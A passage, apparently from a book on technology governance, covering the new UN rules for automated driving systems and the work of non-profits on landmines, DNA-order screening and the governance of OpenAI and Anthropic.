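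In Europe and Japan, a government authority must approve a new type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. In the United States, the maker certifies that its vehicle meets federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can act later if it finds a defect. A treaty under which countries accept each other's approvals therefore doesn't suit the United States, which issues none. Governments put the same technical requirements into two texts, one for each system.

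| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement, with 62 parties | 1998 Agreement, whose parties include the United States, China and Canada |
| Who judges the vehicle | A government approval authority | Whoever national law names, which may be the maker |
| Approvals from abroad | Parties applying the regulation accept them | Countries have no duty to accept them |
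| When it takes effect | Expected at the end of January 2027 | When a country writes it into its own law |

The United Nations (2026) sent the draft regulation to the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement on 30 July 2026. It becomes law after six months unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object. A single country can also stay out by notifying the UN that it disagrees or will not apply the regulation yet. Silence therefore counts as consent, whereas under the Cartagena Protocol on modified organisms an exporter may not treat a country's silence as consent. A country can later stop applying the regulation by giving a year's notice.

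The 1998 Agreement requires less of its members. NHTSA says in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each country should start its own process for adopting all or part of the text. A country that decides it can't adopt the text only has to explain why in writing. Transport Canada accepts in *United Nations Global Technical Regulation automated driving systems* that Canada must write national rules based on at least part of the text.

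The American law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, says the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027. China plans mandatory standards with more detailed requirements than the global text, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The 1998 Agreement lets countries keep stricter rules of their own. The new rules therefore do not yet bind makers in the two countries with the best-known robotaxi fleets.

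Neither text determines whether a vehicle may use public roads without a driver. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968 required every moving vehicle to have a driver. Under an article that took effect in July 2022, a vehicle counts as meeting that requirement while it uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules and national law on its use. The article applies only inside the country whose rules the vehicle meets, so a car allowed to drive itself in Germany is not automatically allowed to do so in France. The United States, China and Japan are not parties to the convention. Countries also set their own traffic laws and decide who pays after a crash and whether a robotaxi company may operate.

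### What a manufacturer must do

Many vehicle rules set a test and a pass mark, such as a maximum stopping distance. This works badly for driving as a whole, because a manufacturer could tune a car to pass twenty known tests but leave it unable to handle other situations. The new rules rely less on pass marks than on how the manufacturer manages safety, what evidence it can present and what happens once the cars are on the road, according to minutes in *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects the forum's papers.

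The maker must first run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from the first design until the last car leaves service. Auditors from inside and outside the company check it periodically. The maker must also define the conditions in which the car may drive itself, such as road types, speed limits, weather and light.

It then writes a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. One claim might be that the car will stop for a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars at night. The argument could be that its sensors detect a person soon enough for the car to stop in time. The evidence might include track tests with dummies, thousands of simulated variations and records from road trials. A reviewer could ask whether any dummies wore dark clothes, or whether the simulator reproduced the glare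 of oncoming headlights.

Makers have to combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, because each has a different weakness. A simulator can run a dangerous situation thousands of times but may get the physics wrong, so the maker must show that the simulator's results are credible. Track tests use real cars in staged situations. Road driving is fully realistic, but some dangers seldom come up. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or extra tests if the evidence does not persuade them.

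Each vehicle must also record safety-related data, protect it from tampering and store it in a format that others can read. After the vehicles go on sale, the maker must monitor them, notify the authorities quickly of the most serious events and report regularly on wider trends. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations to suit vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

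### The competent and careful driver

The system must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. When the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales consulted on British rules, they considered this standard and two others: being safer than the average driver, and matching a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault. Some respondents thought all three were too low.

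Proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* gives makers several ways to show that they meet the standard, including comparing their system with a reference driver and judging its behaviour directly. It does not treat any method as the best, and makers should account for differences between countries.

Suppose the reference driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. These figures are invented for illustration. At 50 kilometres an hour, the driver travels about 14 metres before braking and another 14 while stopping. If a child runs into the road 35 metres ahead, the driver stops in time, so the automated system must too. If the child appears 20 metres ahead, the driver hits the child at about 37 kilometres an hour, and the system must do no worse.

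A careful person might have seen a school and slowed to 30 kilometres an hour beforehand. That driver would stop within about 13 metres and miss the child in both cases. A model that starts when the danger appears leaves out this anticipation, so a system could match the model and still drive less carefully than a good human. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit group, similarly criticised earlier EU draft rules for requiring vehicles to anticipate danger without explicitly assessing whether they did.

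### How many miles a safety claim needs

The most direct evidence would be a long record of driving without serious crashes. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles that vehicles travel. Suppose a maker wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that its system has a lower death rate than this. If deaths happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about e^(−*rn*). A clean record is convincing only if a system no better than average would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of achieving it. That requires *rn* to be about 3, so:

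*n* ≈ 3 ÷ 0.000000012 = 250 million miles

A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need 50 years to cover 250 million miles. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, used a slightly lower death rate and calculated that the required distance was 275 million miles.

Even a system twice as safe as the average would probably fail the test, because it would still cause an average of 1.5 deaths over 250 million miles and have only a 22 per cent chance of causing none. A single death would raise the distance needed to about 395 million miles. After a major software update, it is also doubtful how many of the earlier miles still count.

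It takes far fewer miles to show that a self-driving system causes fewer injuries than to show that it causes fewer deaths, because injury crashes are more common. If human drivers had one injury crash per million miles, three million miles without one would be enough to show that a system had a lower rate. Makers can gather useful evidence about injuries fairly quickly, but they can't show that a new system is less deadly before they put it on the road in large numbers. Regulators have to rely on safety cases before approval and on monitoring afterwards.

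### The crash record of driverless fleets

The International Energy Agency counted about 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, together they would cover 250 million miles in about seven and a half months. But they belong to several companies with different software, so no single system would have driven all those miles.

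The most detailed figures come from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. Its researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death. Because serious crashes were rare, the true reduction in them could plausibly have been anywhere from 39 to 99 per cent. Waymo later reported a reduction of about 90 per cent over 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

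The figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars injured fewer people than human drivers would have on the same streets. The cars have not driven far enough to show whether they are less deadly, because at the national average rate human drivers would have caused only about 1.5 deaths over the same distance. Waymo's researchers also chose the methods, although the company publishes its data. Most of the driving was in warm cities with little snow. Other companies' cars may be better or worse, and Chinese companies publish much less data.

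Crash rates also miss some kinds of bad driving. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The cars had not hit any of the children, so the problem did not show up in crash statistics. Unlike one human driver's mistake, a software fault can affect a company's whole fleet.

What happens after a crash also matters. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits, accusing it of withholding information about the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis a year later. The draft global rules would have required the car to stay where it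 was until someone in charge of road safety told it to move.

American companies have had to report certain crashes to NHTSA since 2021. Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, pointed out that crash counts mean little unless companies also report how many miles their systems drove. In 2026 NHTSA asked to renew the reporting scheme with lighter requirements. Europe has no central agency that collects such reports and investigates crashes, so ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* describes it as "driving blind".

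### The industry's part in the drafting

Companies helped write the rules they will have to follow. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists papers from OICA, the international association of car makers, and CLEPA, which represents European parts suppliers, on the rules' scope and their wording on artificial intelligence. In March 2026 OICA told the forum that the industry was satisfied with the draft. Since October OICA and the TÜV Association have shared the secretariat of the workshops on applying the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The TÜV Association's members sell inspections, so both organisations have a commercial interest in how strict those inspections are.

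Regulators had good reason to involve the companies, which know more than anyone else about how their systems work and fail. But the companies did not get everything they wanted. In comments to NHTSA, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most car makers in the American market, objected that nobody can yet measure the standard of a competent and careful driver, but governments kept that standard. The alliance also called a draft requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions" unachievable, since sensors can be blocked and other people behave unpredictably. It complained that the rules on simulation even covered the qualifications of individual staff. It still supported adopting the rules.

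Consumer Reports agreed with the alliance that the standard needs measurable criteria, but disagreed about who should check the evidence. It warned that without independent review, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The risk is greatest in the United States, where no authority has to approve a car before it goes on sale. The alliance disagreed, arguing that outside testers may lack the technical ability to judge these systems and that their reviews would still be subjective. That may be true, but the maker has much more to gain from a favourable verdict than a reviewer would.

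Volkswagen's diesel cars showed how official checks can fail. Their software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them, and approval authorities in Europe did not notice. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned on-road measurements that helped expose the cheating. The case supports the forum's decision not to rely on fixed tests. It also supports the request in ETSC's *Briefing* (2026) for an EU agency to investigate crashes and publish its findings.

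ETSC's main complaint was about separate rules that the forum approved in the same week. These let driver-assistance systems do more, including starting lane changes themselves on motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The driver remains responsible throughout. ETSC argued that people are bad at watching a machine for a long time and then taking over instantly, and that a car that seems to drive itself encourages them to stop paying attention. Richard Damm, who chairs the working party behind the self-driving rules, said those rules were "not a compromise on safety", but this does not answer ETSC's objection to the assistance rules.

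In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the International Automobile Federation (FIA), which represents motoring clubs, welcomed the self-driving rules as a beginning and said the real test would be how the vehicles perform on the road. The forum has already started a second phase of work. In October 2026 Japan proposed studying systems in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions, because investigators may not be able to find out why such a system crashed.

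Non-profit groups can propose changes to the forum's rules, but they need governments to adopt them. ETSC joined Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway in proposing safer ways for a car to hand control back to a person. One proposal would require the person to be physically in position to drive before the handover. Sentient Futures, a group concerned with the welfare of animals and other minds, asked the forum to count animals as road users. Some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, but they agreed to discuss the idea further.

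### Why agreement was easier here

Commercial gain is the clearest motive. A manufacturer that gets one approval under the 1958 Agreement can sell in many countries without repeating the process, and the approval becomes more valuable as more countries apply the regulation. In *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), CLEPA welcomed the prospect of less fragmentation between the two approval systems. American companies do not get automatic access abroad, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation hopes that similar rules will eventually lead the two groups of countries to accept each other's vehicles.

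Fear of rivals also helped, as it had with the ozone treaty. The US Department of Transportation has described its work on self-driving vehicles as part of a race with China. SAFE (2026), an American energy and national security group, warned that the United States could become a "rule-taker" if it did not help set the standards. China took part too, and Francois Guichard, the UN official who is secretary of the working party, called its role "significant and constructive" in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), an interview with China's state news agency. Neither country wanted the other to write the rules without it. But SAFE also feared that rules on data access and crash reports could expose American technology to spying, much as drug companies had feared inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

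Fear of harm shaped the content of the rules but did little to make a treaty necessary. A dangerous self-driving car mostly hurts people in the country that allows it, and that country can ban it without other countries' help. A government also has little to gain from letting unsafe cars onto its roads while others refuse them. The negotiations were therefore close to a coordination game, in which the main difficulty is choosing a common rule.

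Mutual recognition creates some risk across borders, because a country that accepts foreign approvals depends on the care of the authority that issued them. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for approval authorities also applied to those that merely receive an approval. Britain answered that they applied only to the authority granting it, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). A maker might therefore go to the most lenient authority and then sell the car in other countries that accept the approval. Hackers who attack one company's update system could also reach its cars in many countries at once.

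These risks are still small compared with those of a modified virus, and governments gave up very little to agree on the vehicle rules. The case therefore can't show that commercial gain would persuade a country to abandon a technology it values, or to make a sacrifice that mainly benefits foreigners. Car makers follow a foreign market's rules because they want to sell there. Officials can refuse an unapproved car at the port, but they have no such control over a pathogen that escapes from a foreign laboratory or an AI-enabled cyberattack from abroad.

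## What non-profit institutions have achieved: landmines, DNA orders and AI companies

Non-profit groups could propose changes to the rules for self-driving vehicles, but governments decided what went into them. Other non-profits have taken on larger jobs. Campaigners against landmines helped produce a treaty that the great powers did not want. Biosecurity groups write standards and software for companies that sell synthetic DNA, and OpenAI's founders put a charity in charge of its AI. The landmine campaign achieved the most, largely because it persuaded governments to turn its demand into law.

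### The campaign against landmines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close. Mines are cheap, and soldiers often keep no record of where they laid them. Mines can kill farmers and children decades after a war. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty* estimates that mines have killed or injured 65,000 Cambodians since 1979.

In October 1992, six non-profit groups from the United States and Europe launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). Some knew the damage first-hand because they treated survivors or cleared minefields. According to *Walking Together or Divided Agenda?* (Brem and Rutherford, 2001), the campaign grew from at most 70 groups at its first conference in 1993 to more than 1,300 by 1999.

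Governments first tried to tighten an existing UN treaty on conventional weapons. Those talks ran by consensus, so a few countries could block a ban on landmines. In May 1996 the delegates agreed only on limits, such as forbidding mines that detectors cannot find. About 40 countries at the talks had wanted a complete ban, and Canada invited them to continue the effort elsewhere.

The organisers of the next conference, in Ottawa that October, circulated the final declaration in advance. Governments willing to sign it came as participants, and the rest could only observe, so opponents could not weaken it. At the end, Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited everyone back in December 1997 to sign a finished treaty.

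Austria wrote the first draft of the treaty, and other middle-sized countries took turns hosting the talks. The ICBL held meetings from Mozambique to Japan to pressure governments. At the last round of negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997, delegates could settle disputes by vote, and the ICBL took part in the discussions. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, but the other delegates refused. In December 122 countries signed the treaty without the United States. The ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

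The Ottawa Convention forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, although they can ask for more time to clear it.

The main motive for this treaty was concern for the victims, rather than profit or fear. No industry expected to gain from it, and mines in Cambodia did not threaten Canada or Norway. The death of Princess Diana, who had campaigned for a ban, drew even wider attention to the victims just before the Oslo talks. But most governments gave up little. A 1996 study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, endorsed by officers from several countries, concluded that mines had limited military value. This helped the campaign, because ministers could support a ban without seeming to weaken their armies.

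Campaigners found it much harder to repeat the success with rifles and other small arms. Police forces and armies have lawful uses for guns, so campaigners could not use "no exceptions" as their slogan. Governments also took the issue back into the UN's consensus talks. Brem and Rutherford report that at the first preparatory meeting, in 2000, delegates could not even agree on a date and place for the main conference. AI and genetic engineering are more like guns than mines in that nearly every government wants some of their uses.

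### What happened to stockpiles and casualties

The treaty has no permanent inspectors. Members report on themselves, and the ICBL's researchers check those reports against other evidence in an annual survey. Landmine Monitor (2025) found that 94 member countries had finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. This is probably the treaty's clearest achievement, because those mines can never be laid.

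The treaty's effect on casualties is harder to judge. The researchers recorded about 25 deaths and injuries a day from mines and other leftover explosives in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013, but some wars ended in that period, so the treaty does not explain the whole decline. Casualties have since risen. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 6,929 casualties in 2025, or 19 a day, at least 84 per cent of them civilians.

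Half of those casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty. Mines that armed groups make themselves caused many of the others, and a treaty between governments has little influence over such groups. In 2024, their mines caused 2,077 casualties, compared with 1,540 from factory-made anti-personnel mines.

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas have never joined the Ottawa Treaty. But Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) says that the major holdouts largely avoided using anti-personnel mines for years, which suggests that the norm also influenced non-members. Russia has used these mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. The United States, which had stopped exporting them in 1992, announced two shipments to Ukraine in late 2024.

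### Why five European countries left

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty to gain "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending NATO's eastern border (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*). The three Baltic countries completed their withdrawal in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

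In its formal notice, which the United Nations (2025) circulated, Poland argued that an enemy could exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". This argument rests on fear of rivals. As in version (c) of the two-country example, restraint depended on trust, and Poland could see that Russia was not holding back.

Poland ratified the treaty in 2012 and had destroyed its 16,957 mines by 2016, when invasion seemed less likely than it does now. It plans to make mines again. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the army would be able to mine the eastern border within 48 hours of a threat (Reuters, *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit*, 2026).

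Fear of Russia did not have the same effect everywhere. Norway, which hosted the Oslo talks, also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty. Norway may be more committed to the norm, but mines would also be less useful on its border with Russia, which is short and lies in the Arctic.

Ukraine could not leave the treaty, because a country at war cannot withdraw until the fighting ends. It instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the rules do not allow, and Landmine Monitor has found that Ukraine uses the banned mines. Other members have objected but have no penalty to impose.

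The treaty still has 162 members, including Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga, which joined recently. Most members still accept the norm against mines despite the departures. But the countries that left were among the few members with a strong military reason to want mines, so the norm failed in several of the places where governments had the most to give up.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

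Scientists who need a gene no longer have to extract it from an organism. They can send its sequence over the internet to a company, which can make the DNA and mail it within days. In 2002, researchers in New York State showed they could build a working poliovirus from DNA ordered this way. The industry needed a way to keep dangerous material from people who might misuse it without slowing down everyone else.

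To screen an order, the company checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. It also runs software that compares the order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, an expert reviews the order and may ask the customer to explain it. Most matching orders are legitimate, because harmful organisms share many genes with harmless ones and vaccine researchers have good reasons to study pathogens.

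Companies began screening DNA orders before any law required it. Five of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure. The consortium has since grown and says its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The founders probably acted out of both conscience and self-interest, since one attack with mail-order DNA could ruin the industry's reputation and bring much harsher rules. The biologists who halted some recombinant DNA research in 1974 had similarly mixed motives.

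A consortium of sellers cannot easily set rules for companies that don't join, and outsiders may suspect it of keeping the rules cheap to follow. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the American non-profit that later held talks with Chinese experts on mirror life, took up this problem. In 2020, NTI and the World Economic Forum published a plan for making DNA order screening affordable for any company in the world. NTI then brought companies and scientists together to develop the software and prepared a separate organisation to look after it.

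That organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), opened in Geneva in 2024. It gives away the screening software, called the Common Mechanism, and works with companies and governments on standards. SecureDNA, a Swiss non-profit foundation, offers another free system. The International Organization for Standardization published a standard for DNA screening in 2024. Its standards are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them.

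IBBIS also controls access to sensitive research data, a role that neither a company nor a government could easily fill, because a company might favour its own customers and a government might refuse foreigners. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues published a study in *Science* about a weakness in screening software and the repairs that companies had made. Some of the data could have helped an attacker, but other scientists needed it to check the findings, so IBBIS agreed to keep it and decide who may see it.

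### What it costs to screen when rivals do not

Free software removes only part of the cost of screening. In an invented example, a company makes $10 profit on an average order before screening. The software flags 3 per cent of orders, and an expert's review of each one costs $100, which adds $3 to the cost of an average order. Customer checks add another $1, so screening takes $4 of the $10 profit.

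The company could raise its price to $104, but many customers would then buy from a rival that does not screen, which would also spare them delays and questions. They value a safer world, but each can free-ride on other people's screened orders. If every seller had to screen, all of them could charge about $104 without losing customers to rivals that don't.

The problem gets worse as DNA becomes cheaper, because an expert's time does not get cheaper. If the average price falls to $50 and the profit margin stays at 10 per cent, profit before screening is $5 and the same checks cost $4. Better software could help by raising fewer false alarms. This is one reason the work of IBBIS and SecureDNA has commercial value, even though neither sells anything.

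Protection against misuse is only as strong as its weakest link, so the last fifth of the market matters more than its size suggests. Voluntary standards also have the least effect on the companies that most need them, because firms that join the consortium usually take the danger seriously already.

A large buyer can give companies a commercial reason to screen DNA orders by purchasing only from those that do. The ozone treaty's trade restrictions worked on the same principle, as do the vehicle approvals that car makers need before they can sell abroad.

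### Screening rules in 2026

The United States government is well placed to be that buyer because it funds so much biological research. In April 2024 it published a framework under which scientists with federal grants could buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened their orders. In May 2025, soon after the main requirement was due to begin, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. That July, he nevertheless endorsed the same idea in his AI plan and called for real enforcement. Early in 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would legally require sellers to screen orders from all customers.

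The European Commission proposed a similar duty in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. Companies selling synthetic DNA in the EU, including foreign ones, would have to check orders and customers and report suspicious requests. The European Parliament and national governments have to approve the proposal before it becomes law.

Britain's voluntary guidance, published in October 2024, asks companies to screen DNA orders and researchers to buy from companies that do. China's Biosecurity Law of 2021 requires buyers of certain sensitive biological materials and equipment to register these items so that officials can trace them. The law does not set out a procedure for screening DNA orders, although some large Chinese producers belong to the companies' consortium.

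The non-profits have therefore solved much of the technical problem. They have made screening cheaper and given governments a standard they can copy into law. But they have solved little of the commercial problem, since they can't make a reluctant company use that standard.

### OpenAI's non-profit board

The founders of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set up a non-profit to build AI rather than campaign for rules or offer advice. They announced in December 2015 that its research would be "free from financial obligations", so that it could concentrate on benefiting humanity. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were its first co-chairs, and the backers spoke of $1 billion in pledges.

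OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Training large AI models was becoming too expensive for a charity with that income. In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and committed far more later.

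On paper, the board of OpenAI's non-profit had complete authority. Its duty was to the mission, most of its members held no shares, and OpenAI told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". On 17 November 2023 the board used that authority to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members.

Altman's dismissal from OpenAI lasted five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Many were loyal to Altman, and many expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Investors also pressed for his return. If the board had held out, the company might have lost almost all its staff to Microsoft, which already had rights to much of its technology. Altman came back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

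The board explained the dismissal badly, even to employees who might have supported it. A law firm that reviewed the events found that a breakdown in trust had caused the dismissal, not concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development. The episode was therefore not simply a defeat for safety, but it showed that legal control over an AI company means little if the employees and the suppliers of computing power can go elsewhere.

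### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end its non-profit's control of the business. Former employees, academics and dozens of California charities objected. More importantly, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who have legal powers to protect charitable assets, were examining the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control.

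The two attorneys general allowed the final version to go ahead in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, the legal form that the embryo-editing company Preventive also uses. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model, and the directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests in decisions about safety and security.

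The foundation gave up its claim to all profits above the caps in exchange. Whether that was a good trade depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Let *V* be the total amount that the company eventually earns for its owners, and *C* the most that the capped investors and employees could have received. Under the old rules the non-profit would have got *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* was below *C*. Under the new ones it gets about 0.26*V*, leaving aside later share sales and a right to extra shares if the price rises more than tenfold. The old rules would have paid more only if:

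*V* − *C* > 0.26*V*, or *V* > *C* ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35*C*

If the caps had added up to $1 trillion, for example, the non-profit's new share would be worth more than its claim under the old rules unless OpenAI earned more than about $1.35 trillion. But the caps existed for the extreme case in which AI brings almost unlimited wealth to one company, and in that case the public now has a smaller claim.

The foundation has promised to spend $25 billion, at first on health and on protecting society from the risks of AI. That would make it one of the largest charitable funders in the world. The promise also gives the foundation a conflict of interest that the small charity of 2015 did not have. If its safety committee blocks a profitable model, the foundation loses money it could have spent on curing diseases. At the time of the restructuring, almost all of its directors also sat on the company's board,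 so the same people had to consider the interests of both.

Musk, who had left the board in 2018, sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that its leaders had broken their promise to run it as a charity. OpenAI replied that he had once wanted a for-profit company with himself in charge. In February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit's assets, but OpenAI's board rejected the offer. In January 2026 a federal judge decided that a jury should hear his case. Musk owned a competing AI company, so he had a commercial reason to sue as well as any charitable one. His role points to a gap in the structure, since ordinary members of the public, whom OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit, have almost no legal way to enforce it.

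In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had rushed out the model he used. OpenAI denied responsibility. Seven more lawsuits with similar claims about the same model followed in November. These families evidently did not believe that non-profit control had made OpenAI put safety first, and they turned to the ordinary law that applies to any company.

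### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2021. They set it up as a public benefit corporation from the start, so investors never had to accept a cap on their profits. In 2023 the company added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who own no stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The share of directors they choose was to grow in stages to a majority.

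Anthropic's trust is not a charity and does not own the business, but it does a similar job to OpenAI's foundation. It separates the power to choose directors from the right to profit. The trustees have no $130 billion shareholding to protect, so they should find it easier to accept a costly decision. However, Anthropic has said that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company describes this as a safeguard in case the experiment fails, but it also means that investors could remove the trust's check on them if enough of them agreed.

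Anthropic is preparing to list its shares on the stock market and had filed an amended version of the required documents with American regulators by November 2026. A listing could strengthen the trust, because the company would have to describe the arrangement publicly and could be sued for misleading investors. But it would also make the cost of caution visible every day in the share price. Employees who can easily sell their shares might resent a decision that halves the shares' value, as OpenAI's staff might have in 2023.

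Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not the public, can sue a benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance profit against the company's purpose. In a listed company, they need to hold 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The shareholders most likely to hold that much are investors who want a return.

Both structures also have a limit that better drafting could not remove, because each applies to only one company. If OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trustees forced their company to slow down, competitors could carry on and take its customers. The directors would then have to ask whether restraint would serve the mission better than staying ahead of less careful rivals. Harari described governments reasoning this way about killer robots and engineered babies, and a company with a charitable purpose could do the same.

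### The Dumfries House Principles

A shared promise by the companies could reduce that pressure. In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, to discuss whether they could agree on principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, developed the principles in confidential talks and published them on 4 December. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the participants, along with people from government, universities and charities.

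*King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the ten principles: AI is an engine of progress that must serve people and the environment, caution at the frontier is common sense, and nobody should have unaccountable power over the technology. Their text also mentions "potential existential risks", according to *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (ABC News, 2026). The most specific commitment, reported in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026), is that decisions to kill or convict someone, or to deny a person care or freedom, must stay with a human.

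Accounts differ on whether the companies signed. Citing the BBC, LaCasse calls them signatories in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but adds that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. Faisal reports that the document has no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. Ditchley's announcement mentions only people who contributed. The difference matters because a company can take part in a discussion without promising anything.

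Ditchley says it did not set out to prescribe a system of regulation. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, praised the principles for looking "beyond regulation" to questions about values, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). He may well mean it, but values are also less burdensome for a company than rules. "Prudence at the frontier" includes no measurement, so a developer could train a far more powerful model next month and still call itself prudent.

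The talks did get competitors into the same room, which is difficult. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that the King's glamour and Britain's position outside the contest between the United States and China had helped. Confidentiality probably helped too, as it had at the Pugwash conferences. The King said there had been "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but the public cannot find out which principles the companies resisted or what they persuaded Ditchley to leave out.

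None of the companies Ditchley named is Chinese. Ditchley included Chinese participants in a discussion before the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, so it has the contacts to try again. Until it does, American companies get no reassurance from the principles about the Chinese rivals their government fears most.

### Money and a mandate

Non-profits are good at staying with a problem after politicians have moved on. The ministers who signed the landmine treaty left office long ago, but the ICBL still publishes its count of the dead and injured every year. Clearing mines costs much more than counting victims, and the campaign depends on governments to fund it. Foreign donors gave $761 million for clearance and related work in 2024, and the five largest supplied 62 per cent of it. UN News (2025) reports that programmes suffered when the United States froze its funding in 2025. IBBIS also relies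 on grants, and a funder could change its priorities long before every DNA company screens its orders.

How much public authority a non-profit needs depends on what it is trying to do. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund only had to convince a few dozen scientists, so a good technical argument was enough. Target Malaria wanted to release modified insects among people who had not chosen it, and a government that questioned its right to do so shut it down in days. The landmine campaigners had no public mandate either, but each country joined the treaty through its own government, and voters who disliked the decision could elect someone else to reverse it. The public has no comparable say over OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trustees, although the decisions they oversee could affect far more people than a minefield.

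## What governments have agreed on AI

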